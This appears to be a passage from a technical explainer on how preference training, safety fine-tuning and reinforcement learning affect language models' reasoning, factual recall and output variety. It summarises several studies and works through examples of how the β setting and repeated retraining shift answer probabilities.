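A finished assistant has been through several kinds of training, so if it scores lower than its base model, preference training may not be the cause. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's drops in performance against GPT-3, which had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training. The studies by Lin, Hou and their colleagues are better evidence because they start from the supervised model.

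Safety training can weaken a model's other abilities even when it uses supervised examples instead of RLHF's preference comparisons. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Supervised training on safe answers made these models refuse harmful requests again, but it also made them worse at reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses the same kind of algorithm as RLHF but a different score. In the worked example, a checker would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the fluent but wrong answer a score of 0. With β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer would then fall from 40% to 20% instead of rising to 64%. The two kinds of training can also conflict, for instance if annotators mark down the rechecking that helps a model solve hard problems.

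*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found that, when asked for the answer alone, reasoning models did at least as well as their instruction-tuned counterparts on every test of factual recall. The paper compared eight such pairs to test some researchers' suspicion that reinforcement learning improves reasoning at the expense of facts. The largest gaps were on questions about what a medical code stands for, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54%.

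The instruction-tuned models seem to store many of these facts but fail to retrieve them. The medical codes form a hierarchy, and a reasoning model often works down from the chapter to the group of procedures to the exact code. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to do the same, it scored 72%, and the gap shrank from 24 points to 7.5. A model that scores lower on a knowledge test after post-training may therefore still have the facts but retrieve them less well.

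These pairs don't show that reasoning training restores what preference training removed. Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions, not with base models without any post-training, and the companies' training methods differ in many ways. Zhang's team therefore ran a controlled test, in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about rare facts that it had failed to answer, then tested it on questions about common facts of other kinds that it had also failed to answer.

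| Training method | Correct answers on new facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the right answers | 1.0% |
| Training once on the model's own correct answers | 2.4% |
| Repeating this with fresh answers | 9.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with fresh answers | 10.1% |

Repeated training on fresh answers seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. The test included only facts that the model had previously got wrong, so the score could only go up. The test doesn't show whether the model lost other facts during training.

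### Loss of variety

A model can lose variety without losing any skill. Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, so a model that always gives the same good answer scores at least as high as one that gives ten different good ones.

The formula from the worked example predicts this loss even when the reward model is right. Suppose the reference model starts a story in ten ways, each 10% of the time, and people prefer one of these openings to each of the others 62% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.5 points. With β = 1, that opening's share rises from 10% to 15%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 94%, even though people chose the other opening in more than a third of its comparisons.

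*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measures how alike models' answers have become. It compares 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts on 25 measures, using at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. One measure is embedding distance, which compares texts by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers from the same model were 0.10 apart on average, two from different models 0.18, and two picked at random across all prompts and models 0.90. Different models therefore say much the same things, but their wording differs more, especially in their opening and closing phrases.

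The researchers also compared models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, which alone would suggest convergence, but rose by 9.6% in a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content. Model size and design also changed over these years, so these changes can't be attributed to preference training.

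The paper follows two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their stages of training. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised training, 0.172 after preference training with DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of the convergence in meaning after the supervised stage therefore came from preference training. Many of the models' distinctive habits of layout and phrasing, however, appeared during supervised training, and later stages strengthened some and weakened others. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar training data could explain part of the convergence.

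Earlier studies that the paper cites also found a more complicated pattern. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data and the order of training. Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that overall variety can drop without reducing variety among the good answers, since some of the lost answers may be poor.

Less variety can also make later preference training harder, because annotators and reward models learn little from comparing two nearly identical answers. Hou and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and discarded prompts whose answers had almost the same score. As a model's answers become more alike, developers would have to discard more prompts or add answers from other models.

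### Whether finer or more frequent training would cost more

None of these experiments repeatedly trained a model on new preferences and tested its other abilities after every round. Indirect evidence suggests that the loss grows with the amount of preference training. Even with pretraining text mixed in, OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model did worse on DROP and SQuAD when it was trained for longer. In the study by Lin and colleagues, reward and loss of ability grew together over the ten rounds. Kim and colleagues started from finished assistants, including a Llama model that Meta had already trained with DPO. Their 5.42-point loss therefore came from one more round of preference training on a model that had already had some.

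Learning a subtle preference need not be harmful in itself. In the experiments, training on pairs where the model barely preferred one response to the other caused almost no forgetting and still gave a normal gain. But subtle preferences take far more comparisons to estimate, and training on more data led to more forgetting. Developers may also be tempted to lower β so that small score gaps affect the model's behaviour. For a gap of 0.2 points to have the same effect as a gap of 1 point at β = 1, β must be 0.2. In the worked example, that setting would raise the probability of the fluent wrong answer from 64% to 99%.

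When a developer retrains often, the result depends heavily on which model each round starts from. If every round starts from the original reference model with β = 1, the fluent wrong answer stays at 64% however often the developer retrains. If each round starts from the previous round's model and measures the penalty from there, the effects multiply, and the wrong answer reaches 83% after two rounds, 93% after three and 99% after five. *ATLAS* proposed replacing the reference model regularly so that a model can follow changing preferences, but this would also let any lasting error in the reward model build up. New comparisons would stop this if annotators noticed the error, but they may well make the same mistake again.

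When preferences change slowly, most of a new batch of comparisons repeats what the model has already learned. Kim and colleagues found that such pairs cause the most forgetting and teach the least. A developer could leave them out of training and use them only to check for drift. Frequent updates would then cause less forgetting, but the remaining pairs would include those that require the model to reverse a strong preference, and these also cause forgetting.
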